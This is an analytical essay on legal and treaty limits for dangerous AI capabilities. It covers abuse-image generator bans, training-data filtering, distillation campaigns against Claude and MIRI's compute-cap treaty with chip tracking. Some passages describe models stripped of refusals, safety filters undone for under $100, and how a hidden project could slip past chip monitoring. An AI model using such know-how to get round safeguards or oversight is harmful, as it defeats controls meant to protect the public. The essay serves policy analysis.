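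The British factsheet says that section 72 "will not criminalise AI developers." It targets offenders who adapt a model, whereas the EU's ban mainly targets companies that sell one without adequate safeguards. Each would cover cases that the other misses. Section 72 would probably not have applied to xAI, since Grok wasn't made to generate abuse images. The EU's ban probably doesn't make the developer of an open-weight model responsible if a stranger retrains it to generate them, because retraining seems to count as a significant modification.

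In June, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a directive that would make it a crime to design or adapt an AI system to produce child sexual abuse material, or to distribute such a system (Law Society of Ireland, *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). As of 2 December, the directive still needed formal adoption, after which each country has to write it into national law (INHOPE, *AI-Generated CSAM*, 2026).

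Enforcement is uneven too. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper arrangements for enforcing it. This may matter less for Grok than for small undressing apps. Under the amended act, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of a very large online platform such as X, while national authorities generally supervise the rest.

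### What a generator learns from

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, usually billions of them. LAION-5B, a dataset from the German nonprofit LAION, listed about 5.85 billion links to such pictures on the web, and developers had trained popular generators on parts of it. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that they suspected were abuse images, and child-protection organisations confirmed many of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following August, with 2,236 links removed.

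About one in every 1.8 million entries was suspected abuse material, so a developer could easily have trained on it without noticing. Removing these images is worthwhile regardless of the effect on the model, because each one records a crime against a real child, who suffers again whenever someone copies it. But removal may not eliminate the capability, because a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two without having seen an abuse image.

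In April 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Stability AI and several other companies signed principles from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human. They promised to look for abuse images in their training data, remove them and report them. They also promised to address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual material. Keeping those two kinds of picture apart, or leaving out the pornography, is a limit on creating the capability, and most customers would never notice it. However, outsiders can't easily check that companies have kept the promise.

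Since the EU's ban began, cleaning training data has also become a way to reduce legal risk. The regulation lists it first among possible safeguards, which also include refusal training, content filters and abuse detection systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* advises developers of image, video and audio generators to prioritize filtering their training data.

Filtering is especially important for open-weight image models, which classifiers can't protect. Offenders can still restore the capability by fine-tuning, and some already do. But an offender who trains a model on abuse images has to commit a serious crime to get them, whereas someone restoring a filtered biology model can collect the papers legally. This obstacle is only partial, because the pictures of a particular child used for training may be innocent. Still, the law restricts much of the data needed to relearn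 this capability, as well as the finished tool. Biosecurity researchers would like similar restrictions on new data about dangerous viruses.

### Could the same ban cover hacking or biology?

Section 72 places almost no burden on the public, because only investigators and testers have a lawful reason to own one of these generators. The tool is also fairly easy to define. British courts have judged what counts as an indecent image of a child since 1978, and the image itself is the harm. A jury can look at what a model produces, what its maker trained it on and how the seller advertised it. No government or large company is competing to build a better generator, so no powerful group is asking for an exemption.

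Even so, the ban can't stop someone who adapts an open-weight model at home and tells nobody, or an anonymous seller in a country that doesn't cooperate. It will mostly reach people who trade such models, people whose computers the police have already seized, and websites that ignore a warning. That may make the models harder to find, but it doesn't take the capability away from anyone who already has a copy.

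Britain has had a comparable law for hacking tools for years, but such a law is harder to draft when the tool is dual-use. Under the Computer Misuse Act, making a hacking tool is a crime only if the maker intends someone to commit an offence with it. Supplying one is a crime if the supplier believes that somebody is likely to do so. Parliament had to include these conditions because security firms write and share the same programs. Because a court has to consider what the maker intended or the supplier believed, the law is mostly a limit on use, even though it applies to the person who made the tool.

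The a16z roadmap makes the stronger claim that AI adds no new cyber risk overall, because it helps attackers and defenders alike. The roadmap is right that a ban on models that find vulnerabilities would hurt defenders, but models that write exploits help attackers more. A ban on models adapted specifically to write exploits would do less damage than a general ban on hacking tools, but firms that test their clients' defences and governments that want to hack their enemies would still need exemptions.

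Biology also lacks a simple definition. Nobody can tell just by looking at a new viral sequence whether the virus would spread between people, in the way a jury can recognise an abuse image, and testing it might be dangerous. Vaccine researchers and terrorists might fine-tune a model on the same human viruses. A ban on models "made or adapted" for work on dangerous viruses would cover both groups' models, unless it depended on intent.

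Lawmakers could instead define the offence by the training data. If governments adopted the proposed levels for dangerous pathogen data, they could make it a crime to train a model on the most restricted files without permission. Prosecutors would then have to prove which files someone had used, which is much easier than proving what they planned to do with the model. Such a law would not cover training on papers and sequences that are already public.

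## States outside the rules: the bioweapons treaties and proposals for AI

Britain cannot enforce its ban on generators of abuse images against a seller in a country that refuses to cooperate, and no domestic law can stop a foreign government from building what it wants. Governments can limit one another only by agreement, and in the past century they have made three such agreements on chemical and biological weapons. The first banned only use, the second banned possession but had no inspectors, and the third banned possession and sent inspectors.

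### Three weapons treaties

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, written after the gas attacks of the First World War, banned its members from using chemical or biological weapons against one another in war but left them free to make and store both. Many members, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, also reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used such weapons first.

The Protocol's ban on using gas seems to have held mainly where both sides kept gas weapons and could retaliate. In the Second World War, Germany had new nerve agents and Britain had large stocks of mustard gas, yet neither used gas against the other on the battlefield. Italy, however, gassed Ethiopian troops in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol, and Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, when Iran had little or no gas of its own.

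The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 limits what its members can create. They may not develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep some anthrax. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused government may have a veto.

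The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union joined the convention but expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that studied anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's size only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

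Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. That argument has some force, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a dishonest laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a vial.

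It was also easy for the United States to give up biological weapons, because it had nuclear weapons and President Nixon's advisers thought biological ones were of little use in battle. Few governments think AI has so little military use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. A member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, though none had done so by 2025.

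The Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved the most of these treaties. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. But inspectors can only verify the destruction of weapons they know about. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to drop sarin and chlorine. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

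Inspections worked well on warehouses full of shells but poorly on a weapon small enough to fit in a perfume bottle, so whether they would work for AI depends a good deal on how large a dangerous AI project has to be.

### How long one company's restraint lasts

Just as the American decision of 1969 didn't bind the Soviet Union, a developer that withholds a model doesn't bind its competitors. It gains only the time they need to catch up. One way to estimate that time is to count the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. By this method, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, with a score matching Claude Fable 5.1's. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

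The size of the gap depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day. An average varies less, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the higher figure in October doesn't mean that the gap widened.

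Some of these figures may understate how far open models lag behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

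Even so, six months isn't long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study from late October in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Anthropic still blocks Fable 5.2 from writing such attacks. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

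A delay of several months helps when defenders can use it, as Mozilla did to repair Firefox. It helps much less in biology, where half a year is seldom enough to develop a new vaccine and give it to everyone. Having every open-weight developer filter its training data wouldn't help much either, because a state could undo filters like those tested so far for less than $100 of computing.

### Copying a model through its answers

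Rivals can shorten the wait by distillation. A company sends a stronger model a huge number of problems, saves the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to give similar ones. The company then doesn't have to work out for itself what a good answer looks like, although it never gets the stronger model's weights and its own model learns only what the questions bring out. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

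Doing it to a competitor usually breaks the terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the company described a much larger campaign. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million a day:

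3,000,000 / 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges per account per day

That is one every 100 seconds, day and night. No human customer types like that, although a business running automated software might look similar.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and the totals alone don't show who was behind the accounts or how much the companies' models gained. Moonshot's Kimi is now the best open-weight model, but Moonshot also employs capable researchers, and nobody outside the company can say how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude.

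Anthropic warns that models distilled from another model are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A rival has no reason to copy the refusals. Fable's classifiers give some protection by keeping rivals from collecting Fable's best attacks to train on. But a rival can still collect Fable's ordinary programming, and Claude Opus 5 became better at hacking without any specific training in it. A use limit can therefore keep a customer from getting a dangerous answer while the customer's own model slowly learns to produce one. Rivals could not distil the capability if no developer had created it.

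### Proposals to forbid superintelligence

Some people want governments to agree that nobody will create the most dangerous AI systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed within months. The statement is very short and doesn't explain how governments would know whether others were complying.

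The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, drafted a treaty to fill that gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would have exemptions.

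The draft's upper limit on training is low. The MIRI team estimates that training the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models took about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations, five times the limit. OpenAI's own tests suggest that this model isn't very dangerous. The team chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

Its main reason for limiting creation is that monitoring would become much more intrusive once a dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to watch every computer that could run the model, in addition to the computers that train models, and running a model takes far less equipment than training it.

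The draft would also restrict research, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. A single advance can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by a factor of about seven. The team admits that banning research is normally a bad idea but sees no alternative, since a cap on computing would soon stop being effective if methods kept improving.

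### Counting chips

The MIRI plan relies on controlling chips, because an inspector can't tell from a finished model how many calculations went into it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories. That makes them easier to track than bacteria, which can be grown from a small sample.

The coalition would first look for existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. It would then track each new chip from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running approved models or training new ones.

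The limit of 16 makes more sense with some arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in practice perhaps half that. The number of chips needed to finish a training run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is then

chips = calculations / (5 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶)

| Calculations | Rule that uses this number | H100s needed for 100 days | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins in the MIRI draft | 2 or 3 | 2 weeks |
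| 10²⁴ | Ban in the MIRI draft | About 230 | 4 years |
| 10²⁵ | Stricter duties under the EU's AI Act | About 2,300 | 40 years |
| 10²⁶ | Duties under California's SB 53 | About 23,000 | 400 years |

A hidden group that kept just under the limit would need four years to break the ban, which gives the coalition time to find it. But a group with 230 chips could break the ban in 100 days. Those chips would cost about $7 million at the 2025 price and fit in a modest server room. A satellite would easily spot a data centre with 23,000 chips but probably not that room, so the plan depends on governments having counted almost every chip.

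Data centres are also dual-use. From the outside, one used to serve customers looks much the same as one used to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant devices on the chips that can detect the difference, but until these exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access. The American and Chinese governments would both worry that the inspectors were stealing secrets, as the United States did when it rejected inspections for biological weapons.

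Enforcing the research ban looks harder still. The team thinks it is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But the Soviet Union kept a bioweapons programme with about that many people largely hidden for more than a decade. A modern dictatorship could probably do the same with AI researchers, whose mistakes wouldn't expose the programme the way an anthrax leak can.

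### When good models need less computing

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's training that made the case for counting chips look weaker. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used for Claude, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

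California's SB 53 is written for the most advanced models, but its threshold of 10²⁶ may exclude many of them. McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

The MIRI limit is a hundred times lower than California's, so these figures don't place current Claude models beneath it. But they do suggest that the safety margin is smaller than people thought. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit after

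log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

A model that takes 10²⁵ would need only about half as long. That calculation assumes research continues as usual, which is why the MIRI team wants to stop the research. A cap without a research ban might hold for only a few years, but inspectors would find the research ban the hardest part to check.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the theory that monitors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If leading models need fewer chips, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause couldn't last as long.

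Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on the forum, replied that the news was less dramatic than it sounded. Anthropic had said "most" models, which leaves room for Fable and Mythos to have used more computation. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and that methods developed since then have cut the requirement to a third. Building a similar model would then still take 10²⁶ calculations, or about 23,000 H100s running for 100 days, which inspectors could find. The guess may be wrong, since Anthropic hasn't given figures for individual models, but it is a good reason not to treat the smaller Claude models as proof that the dangerous ones need little computation.

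Developers have also discussed limits tied more closely to a model's ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any fine-tuning. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss can be expressed as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain of the next token as someone choosing among eight equally likely ones.

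A limit on pretraining loss would catch a company that built a better model with fewer chips, which a cap on computing would miss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A developer could stay within the limit and still train a model to be much better at hacking. An inspector would also have to trust the loss the company reported or get inside the company to measure it.

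In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check these figures, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. This resembles the arrangement for chemical weapons inspectors more than anything else a developer has offered, but Anthropic can end it at any time.

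### Would a ban be worth it?

The most obvious drawback is losing the good a forbidden model might have done. A cap on training can't distinguish a model that designs weapons from one that designs medicines, because nobody knows in advance which abilities a given number of calculations will produce. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. They cite estimates by many experts of around a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and argue that no government would tolerate such a risk from a nuclear plant. Readers who think the chance is far smaller will think a cap gives up far too much.

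A second worry is that the ban would need extensive surveillance. Governments would track chips, watch training runs and question scientists about their work, and they might keep those powers for other purposes. The MIRI team replies that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. That is a good reply if somebody is close to building a superintelligence they can control. Otherwise, people would have given up some freedom to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

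The draft treaty would have members begin with export controls and sanctions against a country that stays out, or joins and later leaves. They could then escalate to other means of disrupting a dangerous project, presumably including sabotage or force. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. Because members would keep their chips, a government that left with 23,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 100 days, before sanctions had much effect. Destroying the chips would make cheating much slower, as destroying nerve gas did, but then nobody could use them to run the models that the treaty permits. The team chose to let members keep their chips partly because it thought governments would never agree otherwise.

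It concedes that governments aren't willing to sign even this version. But one country stopping alone wouldn't accomplish much. In 2025 the team estimated that an American pause would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and Raschka's figure for open-weight models is now about half that. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere reached the same level. This is the best argument for an agreement that covers nearly everyone, but it also makes such an agreement very hard to reach.

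### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have so far mostly discussed how AI is used. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Axios reported that the two countries would set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

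An agreement like this is much easier to reach than a ban on training because neither side has to give up a model, let in inspectors or fall behind the other. But because neither gives anything up, both keep everything they need to break it. A drone that waits for an officer's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which the other side will never see. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves every attack or that someone approved the general rules months earlier.

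The nuclear promise may hold anyway, because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever the other side does. The temptation to let a machine decide is stronger with drones, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting without that link. In February the American government pressed Anthropic to drop its own ban on such weapons. If one army started to win battles with them, the other would probably use them too. The retaliation clauses of the Geneva Protocol openly allowed the same kind of response.

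Agreements between governments also do little about private hackers who have downloaded an open-weight model. The United States and China could both keep their promise while criminals used GLM-5.3 to attack hospitals in either country. A shared warning channel might help the two governments recognise such an attack and avoid blaming each other for it.

Supporters of weak agreements can reply that strong ones usually start this way. Scher and colleagues propose starting with measures that build trust and transparency and adding the restrictions later. The Geneva Protocol did lead to a ban on possessing biological weapons, but only after 47 years, and inspections for chemical weapons took longer. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, then within nine years a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will need fewer than 10²². A few chips would then be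 enough to train it, and even the MIRI draft wouldn't require anyone to report those chips.
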